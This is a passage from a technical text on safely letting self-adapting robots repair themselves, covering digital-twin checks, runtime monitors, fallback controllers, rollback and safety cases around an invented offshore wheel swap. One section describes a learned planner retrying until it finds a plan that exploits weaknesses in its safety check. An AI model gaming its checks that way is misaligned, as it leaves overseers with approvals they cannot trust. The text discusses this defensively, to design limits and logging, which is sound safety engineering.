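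These limits are extremely loose. A ship with a 94% chance of a near collision would pass. If the risk were the same in every situation, the second limit would allow about a 5.8% chance each time. The loose limits also make the scores look small. A score can't exceed 0.05 when the limit is 0.95, so the reported score of 0.04999 means a near collision was almost certain.

Vázquez and colleagues point out that all six failures involved the near-collision requirement and scores above 0.04. But SAVE still fixed one variant with a score of 0.04999 by blocking two situations, while failing on two others with the same score.

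Stricter limits would require much more data. If the offshore operator wanted less than a 1% chance of failure over 50 situations, the risk per situation could be only about 0.02%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 15,000 observed situations without a failure, far more than a new kind of repair will have.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that the mathematics doesn't test. The ship must recognise its situation correctly, and engineers must have listed the types of failure beforehand. The disturbances in the experiment changed the chances of moving between known situations, so the results provide little evidence about a situation missing from the list. The model also treats a stopped ship as permanently safe, although another vessel can still hit it. That assumption suits a parked robot better, provided it isn't blocking an aisle.

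This is a useful demonstration of how software can revise and recheck a controller while the system is running, but it is not evidence that the resulting ship is safe. An engineer who includes such a proof in a safety case should also include its assumptions.

### Testing the tests

A repair plan may pass its tests because the plan is good or because the tests are poor. Mutation analysis helps engineers tell which. They plant faults in software, producing "mutants", and count how many the tests detect. If the tests detect 8 out of 10 mutants, the mutation score is 80%.

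*UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted this to robots whose software includes neural networks. Such software can fail because a network is uncertain, even when the code has no mistakes, so UAMTERS makes mutants by randomly switching off parts of the network while it runs. One method switches off individual neurons at nine rates. The other switches off whole blocks, at nine rates for each of five block sizes. Together they make 54 mutants of each network.

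The researchers first remove the tests that the original network fails. They then run the original and the mutants repeatedly on the remaining tests. By the traditional measure, a set of images detects a mutant if the mutant's results differ significantly from the original's on at least one image, such as by missing an object or detecting one that isn't there. A second measure calculates the share of individual objects affected.

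One network finds screws for the Danish laptop robot. The two sets of test images gave very different results:

| Test images | Number of images | Mutants detected | Objects affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal lighting | 25 | 11 of 54 | 0.0% |
| Under- and overexposed | 125 | 54 of 54 | 0.8% |

An engineer with only the normal images would have missed most of the mutants. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second set is five times as large and so has more chances to detect a mutant. The last column also shows that a small effect is enough for detection, since fewer than one object in a hundred was affected.

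The second measure is more useful when tests score the same on the traditional one. For a PAL robot's face detector, all three sets of images detected every mutant, but the share of objects affected was 66% for images with one to three faces, 50% for four to nine, and 33% for ten or more.

Lu and colleagues propose using these scores to support the legitimate step, but their experiment tested sets of images, so it doesn't show how well any check catches a bad repair plan. The offshore operator could try the same idea directly on plans. Engineers would take a good plan for the wheel swap, make 20 faulty versions of it and count how many the checks reject.

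Suppose the checks reject 17 of 20 deliberately faulty plans. One of the plans that pass replaces the left wheel instead of the right, and the checks miss this because the simulated robot is symmetrical. Another only half-tightens the new module, which passes because the simulation treats every locked module as secure. The third omits the step that records the new wheel in the digital twin. Each of these plans reveals a missing test, which is more useful than the 85% score. That score doesn't mean the checks would stop 85% of real faulty plans, because the planner can make mistakes that no engineer thought to plant.

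The engineers should also put some good plans through the check, because a check that rejects every plan would catch all 20 bad ones but also block every repair.

### Adding a margin for the twin's errors

Even with good tests, the twin's predictions will be slightly wrong. The operator can allow for this by measuring its past errors. Suppose the twin predicts that the hottest motor will reach 92 °C on the drive home, and the operator has 200 past comparisons between predicted and measured temperatures. In each comparison, the residual is the measured temperature minus the predicted one, so a positive residual means the motor was hotter than predicted.

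The software sorts the 200 errors from smallest to largest. For a 95% bound, it takes the one at position:

$$k=\lceil(200+1)\times0.95\rceil=191$$

The brackets mean rounding up. If the next drive resembles the past ones, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the chance that it is no larger than the 191st is at least 191/201, or about 95%. This method is called conformal prediction, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. Here the 191st smallest error is 11 °C:

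| Plan for driving on three motors | Prediction | 95% bound | Decision at a 100 °C limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed | 92 °C | 103 °C | Rejected |
| Half speed | 84 °C | 95 °C | Approved |

Without the margin, the software would have approved the faster drive.

The 95% figure holds only if the new drive resembles the old ones, but the past errors came from a robot with four working motors, and this drive uses three. Suppose the old comparisons were made at the usual 60 °C, which is 40 degrees above the air temperature. On the half-speed drive, the motor should run 64 degrees above the air temperature. If the twin's errors grow in proportion to the heating, the margin becomes 17.6 °C instead of 11 °C, the bound rises to 101.6 °C, and the robot should have rejected the plan.

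A 95% bound is also rather weak for something a fleet does routinely. If the 100 robots made 800 drives home a year in total, with bounds exactly at the limit, up to about 40 of those drives could overheat a motor. Most drives should have bounds further below the limit. To get a 99.9% bound by this method, an operator would need at least 999 comparisons, all from similar drives.

### When the same twin proposes and approves

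The main objection to checking a repair plan in a digital twin is that the planner may have used the same twin to produce it. An error in the twin's model can then lead the planner to choose a bad plan and also let that plan pass the check.

In the earlier example, salt on the motor housing raised the motor's temperature from 60 to 75 °C, a 37.5% larger rise above the air temperature. With the same percentage increase, a salted motor on the half-speed drive would settle at 108 °C. A twin that doesn't model the salt still predicts 84 °C, adds its 11-degree margin and approves the plan at 95 °C.

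A sensible first precaution is to compare the twin with the robot before planning anything. If the motor already runs 15 degrees hotter than predicted, the twin's error is larger than the margin, and the software should stop approving plans until somebody explains the difference. This check would catch the effect of the salt, which also matters in ordinary driving, but not a wrong assumption about dragging a dead wheel, which has no effect until the motor is off.

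The operator could add a second model, which helps if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each approves 5% of unsafe plans. If their mistakes are independent, 0.25% of unsafe plans pass both. If half of the first model's mistakes have a cause that also makes the second model approve the plan, 2.6% pass both. Two teams can easily write different software and both assume a clean motor. A second model based on measurements from old, dirty motors would help more than another set of equations for a new motor.

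A physical trial is better evidence because the real motor takes part in it. The robot could drive on three motors at half speed in an open area where it would block nothing if it stopped. The trial has to last long enough, however. If the motors start at the air temperature of 20 °C, the invented motor equations give:

| Time into the trial | Twin's prediction | Salted motor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
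| 5 minutes | 46 °C | 48 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 20 minutes | 76 °C | 89 °C | 12 °C |
| 32 minutes | 82 °C | 100 °C | 18 °C |

After five minutes, the difference is too small to notice. After 20 minutes, it is clear, and the motor is still 11 degrees below its limit. After 32 minutes, the trial, which was meant to protect the motor, has damaged it. The robot therefore needs a rule for stopping the trial early, and that rule should use the temperature sensor instead of the twin.

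The remaining option is to set stricter limits outside the twin's validity range. Driving on three motors is outside that range, so the software could use the larger, scaled margin and approve only plans with predicted temperatures below about 83 °C. This would have stopped the half-speed plan, but a slightly slower one could pass and still heat a salted motor to about 106 °C. A safe limit would have been 78 °C, but the operator could have calculated that only by knowing about the salt. Stricter limits leave some room for unknown errors, but they don't establish how much room is enough.

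The trial is the best of these replies for the drive home. It helps much less with the wheel swap, because the robot can't test unlocking a wheel without actually unlocking it. The partner can rehearse its approach and grip, but after that the operator has to rely on independent models, generous limits and, where the step is hard to undo, a person's approval.

### Plans written by learned models

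The planner described so far could be a simple program that chooses from ten prepared plans, all of which engineers can check before the robot leaves the factory. A language model or another learned planner can write a new plan, so the check has to happen on the robot each time. RoboSAPIENS always intended to use deep learning in its planning step, which is one reason it added the legitimate step.

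Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that large learned models should be constrained assistants, and that other software should independently check their output wherever engineers can formally define "correct". They also warn against treating a digital twin, or any similar model of the world, as unquestionable truth. The paper is a research agenda that gives reasons for this arrangement but does not test it.

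On the offshore robot, the constraint could be a short list of permitted steps, such as drive, brake, grip, unlock, insert and lock, each with fixed limits on speed and force. The language model can use these steps in any combination, but the software rejects anything else before the simulation starts. A plan in this form is also small enough for a model checker to search.

When the software translates a language model's plan into permitted steps, it may silently drop a step that has no permitted equivalent. For example, "support the robot, then unlock the wheel" could become just "unlock the wheel." The software should therefore reject any plan it can't translate completely. If the translated plan passes the checks, the robot should carry out that version, because it is the one that was checked. The checks should ignore the language model's explanation of its plan, however convincing.

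AI-generated scenarios like those for PAL's robot can add test cases that people overlooked. Zheng and colleagues also see a role for learned models in drafting requirements, provided that engineers or tools check the drafts for consistency, trace them to the system's real requirements and compare them with observed behaviour. That is reasonable, but if one model writes both the plan and all the tests, the tests can contain the same errors as the plan. For example, a model that doesn't consider salt when planning the drive probably won't consider it when testing the drive.

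Learned planners can also keep trying. In Dan's experiment, language models diagnosed faults far better when they received a simulator's output, so it makes sense to tell the planner why its plan failed. The difficulty is that the planner may then find a plan that exploits a weakness in the check. Suppose every plan it writes is unsafe, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is:

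$$1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%$$

That figure is for 20 attempts and falls to 14% with three, so the operator should limit the number of attempts and have the robot escalate if the last one fails. The log should also keep rejected plans, because a plan that passed on the twentieth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passed on the first.

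## Limiting the robot while it carries out a repair

A robot still needs limits while it carries out an approved plan, because the approval depends on assumptions that may be false. The invented wheel swap might pass the checks on the assumption that the partner robot can grip the worn wheel firmly. If salt has made the wheel slippery, the partner may drop it.

A half-finished repair can also be more dangerous than the fault. A robot with a worn bearing can still drive slowly, but once a wheel is off it can't drive and may tip over if nothing supports that corner. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which steps the software must refuse and what both robots should do if the repair stops halfway.

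### The trustworthiness checker

CORDIS lists the trustworthiness checker and the legitimate step among RoboSAPIENS's main innovations. The checker sits between the adaptation loop and the robot's controller and contains monitors that each test a basic rule. When the offshore loop sends the command to unlock the left rear wheel, the checker compares the command with the latest sensor readings and either passes it on or blocks it.

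The checker must also confirm that the loop verified the plan. RoboSAPIENS's designers call this a fundamental problem and suggest, among other things, attaching a verification certificate to the plan. The checker can also use past data, models and any traffic it observes between the loop and the robot.

The checker can't detect when a plausible sensor reading is false. If the brake sensor is stuck on "engaged", the checker may let the robot unlock a wheel on a ramp. It also can't block a command that bypasses it. The project's design requires messages to pass through the checker "at least" when the loop acts to reduce its own uncertainty, for example by ordering a test movement. The offshore operator should go further and send every unlocking command through the checker, including those from people on shore.

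NTNU's *Methods to produce MAPE-K trustworthiness checkers ensuring safe self-adaptation (Fraunhofer lead)* schedules integrating the checkers with the loop for 2026, the project's final year. RoboSAPIENS's *Trustworthiness Checker*, a tutorial, shows that the software exists and works with ROS 2, a widely used software platform for robots, but not that it stops unsafe commands on a working robot.

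### From a written rule to a response

The checker relies on runtime verification, which means comparing what a system does with a formal rule while it runs. The program that makes the comparison is a runtime monitor. According to *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024), this method covers only the runs that actually happen, but it gives precise information about them. For the wheel swap, engineers would go through five steps:

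1. **Write the rule in plain words.** "Never unlock a wheel unless the brake is on and the partner is gripping the wheel."
2. **Turn it into a formula.** In the notation below, **G** means "always" and the arrow means "requires":

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{unlock request}\Rightarrow \text{brake on}\land\text{partner gripping})$$

3. **Define each term by a measurement.** "Partner gripping" might mean that the gripper has measured at least 40 newtons of force for one second.
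4. **Generate the monitor.** Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *Stream-Based Monitoring with RTLola*, require a monitor to be correct by construction, free of runtime errors and limited to a fixed amount of memory however long it runs.
5. **Choose the response.** The monitor could reject the request, or it could put the robot into a recovery mode.

The third step is easy to underestimate. If the gripper has closed on the wheel guard instead of the wheel, it can still measure 40 newtons and satisfy the formula. Sometimes the robot doesn't produce the needed measurement. The research website Autonomy and Verification describes Varanus, a tool for monitoring a robot system called MASCOT. Varanus checks logs after the event, and MASCOT doesn't yet produce the information its safety rules need.

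A monitor can prevent a violation only if it checks the request before the robot acts on it. It can reject an unlocking command, but if the brake slips after the wheel is unlocked, it can only react. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023) points out that a monitor can show that a robot has broken an "always" rule, but even a clean record can't show that the robot has satisfied it, because the robot might break it at the next step.

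Some evidence comes from physical robots. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot designed to grasp space debris, for which researchers wrote 20 requirements. Runtime monitors detected faults that the researchers had planted. In the experiments, some requirements that had appeared to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

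### Monitoring actions that take time

Unlocking a wheel takes several seconds, and conditions can change in that time. ROS 2 handles long tasks as "actions". One program sends a goal, and another accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result. The first program can also ask to cancel the goal. These messages travel over five channels, and earlier versions of ROSMonitoring, a runtime verification tool, couldn't group them by goal. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) added this grouping in *ROSMonitoring in Action*.

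The monitor can reject a goal before the robot accepts it. Once the robot has accepted it, the monitor has to send a cancellation, because blocking the progress reports would hide the action without stopping it. For example, if an offshore monitor blocked only the message "lock half open", the lock would keep opening.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested the tool on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. They wrote three rules:

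- The robot may start driving only if its arm is folded or in a compact carrying position.
- The arm may not start a new movement while the robot is driving.
- The gripper may not start opening while the robot is driving.

In one test, the robot received a command to unfold its arm during a five-metre drive. In another, it received a command to open its gripper after driving two metres with a box. The arm moved in the first test and the box fell in the second when the monitor was absent, but with the monitor the robot rejected both commands and kept driving.

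These tests show that the tool can coordinate driving and arm software that otherwise run independently, but neither test included a driving request that the first rule should have rejected. The rules also appear to leave a gap. Suppose the arm starts to unfold and a driving request arrives a moment later, while the arm still measures as folded. The first rule allows the drive, and the second doesn't apply because the arm started first. The robot then drives with its arm unfolding, even though the monitor has enforced every rule correctly. A fourth rule against starting to drive while the arm is moving would close the gap.

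Monitoring also takes time. In a separate benchmark of very short computing tasks, the median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor as without it. In the largest setting, 400 tasks took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9, or about 20 milliseconds more per task. The delay could be longer in real use, because the benchmark ran tasks one at a time and approved every message without evaluating a rule.

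Adding 20 milliseconds to each action in a 20-action wheel swap would lengthen the repair by 0.4 seconds, which hardly matters. But a limit on gripping force might have to act within a millisecond, so it belongs in the motor controller or in dedicated hardware. Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL*, propose monitors that sit on the same chip as the processor and whose rules can be changed in the field.

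### Switching to a simpler controller

Rejecting a command isn't enough if the robot is already moving towards something. In the Simplex arrangement, a complex controller does the work while a monitor checks its behaviour, and a simple controller serves as a fallback. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes a fallback that takes control when the main system behaves unexpectedly. This suits learned controllers because engineers can verify the small fallback thoroughly even if they can't verify the large network that way.

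It works only if the switch happens while the fallback can still recover. For a fallback that brakes, the distance needed is:

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the deceleration. Suppose the offshore robot approaches its partner at 0.5 metres per second, the delay is 0.2 seconds and the deceleration is 0.25 metres per second squared. The robot needs 0.6 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch controllers while the robot is still at least that far from its partner.

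Suppose the robot brakes with its wheel motors, and the worn one is off. It has lost a quarter of its braking and needs 0.77 metres to stop. If the monitor still switches to the fallback at 0.6 metres, the robot hits its partner at 0.25 metres per second. The monitor and the fallback both worked as designed, but the engineers had verified them for a robot with four working motors.

Switching earlier solves this, but then the robot can't get close enough to dock. A better rule lowers the speed limit as the robot gets closer. At 0.05 metres per second, the damaged robot can stop within 2 centimetres. The monitor also needs a distance sensor that the complex controller doesn't use, or one faulty reading could cause errors in both.

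### When stopping is dangerous

Many fallback controllers just stop the robot. That is usually sensible for a wheeled robot on an open floor, but a robot that stops in front of an emergency exit creates a new danger. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS and it may lose its signal. Because a drone can't just switch off in mid-air, its designers wanted it to retrace its path and land safely after a failure.

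The partner robot could stop by freezing its arm with the motors powered, which keeps hold of the wheel but uses the battery. It could instead cut the power, but then it may drop the wheel unless the gripper locks mechanically. The fallback therefore has to depend on how far the wheel swap has got.

To continue the invented case, suppose the robot has a folding prop that locks mechanically and holds up one corner without power. The partner brings the new wheel before anyone unlocks the old one. The two robots exchange a message every half second, and each assumes that it has lost contact after missing three in a row. Neither can then ask the other what it is doing, so their responses have to be safe together:

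| State of the swap | Rule in this state | Damaged robot's response to lost contact | Partner's response to lost contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, partner approaching | Brake on, no exit blocked | Stays parked | Stops, then backs away |
| Prop down, old wheel locked | No power to the wheel motors | Keeps the wheel locked | Lets go and backs away |
| Old wheel unlocked but still on | Partner keeps its grip | Locks the wheel again | Holds still |
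| Old wheel off | Prop stays down | Stays on the prop | Puts down the wheel it is holding, within reach |
| New wheel on but unlocked | Partner keeps its grip | Locks the wheel if it is fully in place | Holds still |
| New wheel locked | Prop stays down until a second sensor confirms the lock | Stays on the prop | Lets go and backs away |

In the third state, the damaged robot requests permission to unlock the wheel, and the partner agrees. If communication then fails, the partner can't detect whether the lock has opened. It should treat the lock as open and keep holding the wheel until it receives confirmation that the lock is closed. Because the partner's battery limits how long it can hold the wheel, a small, cheap light beside the lock, visible to the partner's camera, would provide a second way to confirm that the wheel is secure.

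The message timing also limits how fast the arm can move. The partner detects a loss of contact after three missed messages, which takes 1.5 seconds. In that time, an arm moving at 2 centimetres per second would pull the wheel another 3 centimetres, perhaps far enough to take it off. At 0.5 centimetres per second, the arm would move less than 1 centimetre.

The pair is in its worst position once the old wheel is off. The partner should keep that wheel nearby until the new one is locked, because a wheel with a worn bearing is far better than no wheel. If contact returns, the robots should compare measurements before continuing, since the lock may have moved while contact was lost. If the measurements disagree, the robots should stay where they are and refer the problem to shore.

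### Changing the rules when the robot changes

A robot with a different wheel module may need a different speed limit or a new rule about its lock. Replacing the monitor's rules during a repair is risky because the monitor may have to remember earlier events. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) shows when a running monitor can switch to a new rule using only the information it has stored.

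In their example, a legal deadline for notifying people drops from 30 days to 15. This change always works because the monitor was already tracking the time since each event. Offshore, the operator could likewise shorten the time a wheel may stay unlocked from ten minutes to five. Lengthening the limit from five minutes to ten can fail, because a monitor that has stored only "more than five minutes" can't distinguish seven minutes from twelve. A monitor that has stored nothing can't apply any new rule that depends on past events.

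An alternative is to stop the old monitor and start a new one. Hublet and colleagues note that the new monitor then needs a saved record of earlier events and may have to reprocess much of it. Without that record, a monitor restarted during the wheel swap might fail to account for the wheel being unlocked.

*Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (2023) takes a more practical approach by cataloguing prepared rule changes that preserve the monitor's progress. Hublet and colleagues provide a general test for any pair of rules in their notation, but with real-valued times it can require an impractical amount of computation in the worst case. Engineers should therefore work out the permitted changes on shore beforehand. The offshore robot can wait to make most changes until it is parked with all four wheels locked.

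As with the twin's reference values, the software shouldn't be able to loosen the rules that limit it. It could lower the speed limit by itself when a motor fails, but only a person on shore should be able to raise the limit above its approved value. Tightening the rules also needs some care. For example, a new rule that the gripper must never open would leave the partner holding a wheel indefinitely.

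### Rolling back a failed software change

New software can also be unsafe without breaking any rule. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new grasping program that grips 40% harder and skips an optional alignment check. The force stays below the limit, so the monitor allows every grasp. But the procedure for returning to the old program relies on that alignment check, so the update makes recovery harder.

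Their system treats each new version as a candidate. It first checks whether other software can still call the new version, whether existing rules cover what it does, whether its behaviour has changed for the worse, and whether the robot could recover if it failed. The system then tests the candidate in isolation and runs it in shadow mode, where it receives live inputs but controls nothing. After that the system can activate the candidate, in some cases only with a person's approval. It continues to monitor the new version and restores the previous one if the new one behaves badly.

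Qin and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. They compared it with never updating and with installing every update immediately:

| Result in the final round | No updates | Immediate updates | Checked updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Runs that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

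The safety result is strong for a simulation, but the claim that checking updates preserves most of their benefit is weak. Immediate updates raised task completion by 7.4 percentage points over no updates, while checked updates raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. Even this comparison is rough because the results varied so much between runs.

In a separate screening test, the first checks stopped 18 of 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 good ones. Qin and colleagues say that later stages caught the subtle faults that got through. In another test, under three sets of operating conditions, the system stopped every faulty version but apparently also rejected 54% to 64% of the good ones. (The paper calls this a false-accept rate, which doesn't make sense if no faulty version got through.)

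Shadow running caught 40% of the problems that the system detected before activation. That supports testing with live inputs, although most of the figures for what happens without a given stage were recalculated from recorded runs rather than measured in new ones.

Rollback succeeded in about 80% of attempts when the researchers disturbed the sensors, the motors' timing or the positions of objects. That rate is too low for a robot to rely on rollback alone. The offshore operator should therefore keep the fallback controller out of the update, so that it still works if both the new version and the rollback fail.

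To roll back a bad update to the driving software, the robot should park, disable the new version, restore the old one, and then check that the monitor's rules match it. The record of parts must stay current, however. If a wheel has been replaced since the old version last ran, restoring that version's settings too would make the software control the new wheel as if it were the old one. Rollback also can't reverse physical mistakes, such as dropping a wheel during a repair.

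### Protecting data, commands and updates

All these limits depend on messages that an attacker might change or block. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) analyses accidental faults and attacks together in a drone's MAPE-K loop. False readings from the drone's distance sensor could send it into an obstacle, and a flood of messages could stop its commands from getting through. For the offshore pair, a blocked link has the same effect as a broken one, so both robots can respond to either in the same way.

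Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The sender uses a secret key to add a code to the message, and the receiver rejects the message if the code is wrong. A wheel command should also name the robot and the wheel and include a time and a sequence number. Otherwise, someone could record a genuine unlocking command and replay it when the robot is on a ramp. The operator should sign software updates and new monitor rules with a key that isn't stored on any of the robots.

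An authenticated message can still contain a false reading or a bad command. A faulty current sensor can send an authenticated reading that is 0.6 A too high, and an attacker who controls the digital twin could send dangerous commands with valid codes. The monitor on the robot must therefore apply the same rules to authenticated commands as to any others.

Rollback, which means installing an old version of the software, can also conflict with update security. Robots often refuse old software because an attacker could reinstall a version with a known weakness. The operator could allow rollback only to the last approved version, and withdraw that permission if somebody finds a serious flaw in it. If a security key expires while the wheel is off, the robot should treat this as lost contact and stay on its prop.

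## Returning the robot to service and updating the safety case

After the partner locks the new wheel in place, the offshore robot can probably drive, but the operator doesn't yet know whether it should. The swap may have failed to fix the original fault or introduced a new one. It has also made some of the evidence for the robot's safety outdated.

### Faults that come from the repair

In May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines TriStar left Miami with oil leaking from all three engines, because mechanics had fitted the same small part to each engine without its rubber seals. The crew shut down one engine, the other two failed, and the crew restarted the first in time to land. A three-engined aircraft can survive losing one engine, but the spare engines help little when mechanics make the same mistake on all three. The offshore fleet has the same weakness, because all 100 robots use one wheel-swapping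 program.

In June 1990, a cockpit window blew out of a British Airways jet, and the rush of air pulled the captain halfway out. He survived. A maintenance manager had fitted the window with bolts, nearly all of them slightly too narrow. He had matched them by eye, and the rules didn't require anyone else to inspect the work.

These accidents show how a repair can cause a failure, but not how often this happens. Suppose the offshore fleet makes 400 wheel swaps a year and 1% of them leave a wheel loose, which makes four loose wheels a year. If half the swaps replace healthy modules because the diagnosis was wrong, two of those four loose wheels come from unnecessary swaps.

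### From repaired to working

The tests should therefore look for damage from the swap as well as for the original fault. For the offshore robot, the procedure could be:

1. **Confirm the part and the software.** The robot reads the serial number from the module's chip, and the partner's camera reads the label. Both must match the repair plan. The software version in the motor must be one that engineers have tested with the rest of the robot. While the robot is still on its prop, it turns the new wheel slightly and the partner checks that the correct wheel moved.
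2. **Test with a measurement that the repair logic didn't use.** The diagnosis relied on motor current, so a vibration sensor on the robot's body is a better judge of the result. The partner also pulls on the wheel with a set force, then repeats the pull after a short drive, because a badly seated lock can hold while the wheel is still and work loose when it rolls.
3. **Re-fit the twin.** This happens only after the robot has passed its tests. A new bearing might start with friction of 1.1 A and settle at 1.0 A as the grease spreads, so the operator should wait for it to settle before freezing a new healthy reference.
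4. **Compare the robot with its state before the fault.** The robot repeats a drive that it recorded when it was healthy, on the same floor and with the same load.
5. **Restore duties in stages.** The robot first works at half speed near its partner, then does ordinary rounds in areas where it would block nothing if it stopped, and finally returns to all its duties.
6. **Record everything.** The record includes both serial numbers, the software versions, the approvals, the failed attempts and the raw readings. A bare "pass" is no use if engineers later find that the limit was wrong.

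The fourth step can reveal trouble that a check of the new wheel alone would miss:

| Motor | Current before the fault | With the worn bearing | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front left | 4.0 A | 4.0 A | 4.0 A |
| Front right | 4.0 A | 4.0 A | 4.3 A |
| Rear left (replaced) | 4.0 A | 4.6 A | 4.0 A |
| Rear right | 4.0 A | 4.0 A | 4.0 A |

The total current is still above its healthy level of 16.0 A, although it has fallen from 16.6 to 16.3 A since the repair and the new wheel looks perfect. The front right wheel now has a problem, perhaps because it overheated on the way to the partner.

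How long each stage should last depends on how soon a bad repair becomes apparent. If badly fitted wheels come loose at a constant rate, after ten hours of driving on average, a trial with 24 hours of driving reveals 91% of them and one with 48 hours reveals 99%. If the robot fails a test at any stage, it should park and escalate rather than order another swap, because a second new wheel won't help if the diagnosis was wrong.

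### What a wheel swap does to the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, describe the usual layout, in which engineers split a broad claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. One small branch for the offshore robot might be:

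- **Claim:** No wheel comes off while the robot is driving.
- **Argument:** A wheel stays on if its lock is strong enough, the lock is closed before the robot moves, and the robot never opens it while driving.
- **Evidence:** Strength tests of the lock, the pull test on this wheel, and a model-checking result for the unlocking software.
- **Assumption:** The wheel module is the approved design.

After a swap, the operator has to go through the whole case and decide what still stands:

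| Claim | After the swap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The lock design can hold a fully loaded wheel | Still valid | The new module has the same lock |
| The monitor rejects unlocking commands when the brake is off | Still valid | The monitor and its rules are the same |
| This wheel is locked | Needs new evidence | The old reading was for another wheel |
| The robot can stop within 0.6 metres | Needs new evidence | The new motor does a quarter of the braking |
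| The twin's temperature error is below 11 °C | Needs new evidence | Past comparisons used the old motor |
| The rear left bearing has 22 days left | Collapses | That bearing has gone |
| A technician fitted and inspected every wheel | Collapses | The partner robot fitted this one |

The last row shows the most serious problem. Retesting the wheel can't restore the claim there, so the operator needs a different argument about how reliably the partner fits wheels. A module from another supplier would weaken the safety case further, because it would also cast doubt on the strength tests.

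### Listing what could go wrong

A safety case covers only the hazards that somebody thought of. The textbook example in Yan and colleagues' paper includes the assumption "All hazards have been identified", which is a strong assumption for a robot that changes itself. Two studies from the RoboSAPIENS project examined whether language models could help engineers identify more hazards.

For *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models*, researchers gave ten models the written requirements of the project's four robots. They asked seven questions about where uncertainty comes from, what it affects and how to reduce it. Eight practitioners, a senior and a junior one for each robot, then rated the answers without knowing which model had written them:

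| Robot | Answers that practitioners agreed with, by model |
|---|---|
| Laptop disassembly | 65–72% |
| Indoor delivery fleet | 83–88% |
| Ship | 79–86% |
| Robot working beside people | 63–76% |

Most encouragingly, the practitioners said that some of the uncertainties were realistic and new to them. The percentages are harder to interpret. People who worked only on development often disagreed or stayed neutral because they couldn't judge problems that arise in operation. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones might do better.

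When Sartaj and colleagues tested their tool, which builds on this idea, each of the 16 practitioners had 40 minutes to explore at least five questions, correcting the model's answers by scoring them, giving examples or pointing to categories in a prepared list. The average ratings out of 5 were:

| Feature | Rating |
|---|---|
| Structured prompts | 4.25 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.88 |
| Correcting answers with examples | 3.69 |
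| Correcting answers with scores | 3.62 |
| The model's answers | 3.56 |
| Correcting answers with categories | 3.38 |

People liked how the tool organised their work more than the answers. Only half gave the answers one of the top two ratings.

Neither study measured how many hazards were missing from the lists, which matters most for a safety case. A better test would be to take ten faults that had occurred in real robots, hide them from the engineers, and count how many the engineers listed with and without the tool.

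### Formal evidence for a maintenance robot

Once engineers have listed the requirements, software can produce some of the evidence. In Yan and colleagues' method, an engineer writes each requirement in a restricted form of English, and software translates it into a formal statement and sends it to a suitable checking tool. FDR, a model checker, handles most rules about behaviour. PRISM calculates probabilities, and Isabelle, a theorem prover, can check some models that FDR can't, such as those containing real numbers. The software then attaches the result to the relevant claim in the safety case, replacing any older result. It includes failed checks and marks them as failures.

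One of their four examples is a maintenance robot, the RoboSAPIENS machine that unscrews laptop screens. Its software follows a version of the MAPE-K loop. The engineers wrote four requirements and generated the statements for FDR to check:

| Requirement | Physical problem that it doesn't cover |
|---|---|
| The knowledge store always supplies an image when asked for one | The camera lens is dirty |
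| The planner can reach the step where it makes a plan | The plan calls for a screwdriver bit that has worn down |
| The planner never gets stuck with no possible next step | The bit slips out of the screw |
| The planner never runs forever without communicating | The screw breaks |

The paper includes the generated statements but reports no pass or fail result for this robot, so it shows that the method can express these requirements but not that the robot's software meets them.

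The first requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because the formal version doesn't require the image ever to arrive. It only forbids the knowledge store from doing anything except receiving more requests between a request and the image. A knowledge store that froze after the first request would therefore pass. The third requirement wouldn't rule this out, because it covers only the planner.

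The paper reports results for a mail delivery robot. The robot had to have a less than 50% chance of running out of power at each of eight offices, and PRISM confirmed this in about 40 seconds per office. But a robot with a 12% chance of running out at each office would also pass, even though it would be stranded somewhere 96% of the time. The proof is sound, but a reviewer should ask who chose the 50% limit.

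The automatic steps took less than 0.7 seconds in the largest example. Writing a requirement in the restricted English took 5 to 10 minutes, while the manual work it replaces takes roughly 4 to 12 minutes. The method therefore saves little time on the first check, but a lot whenever the software changes and the same requirement needs checking again.

All these results are about a model of the software, so they don't show that the working code matches the model, or that the camera, screwdriver and screws behave as assumed in the model. Hardware tests revealed such gaps in the debris-grasping robot that Farrell and colleagues describe. For the offshore robot, a proof can support the claim that the software never sends an unlocking command while the robot is driving, but only a physical test can support the claim that the lock is closed.

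### Safety cases that change during operation

If software can generate evidence, it can also update the safety case while the robot is working. Yan and colleagues suggest doing this in the legitimate step, so that a change goes ahead only if the updated case still supports the robot's safety.

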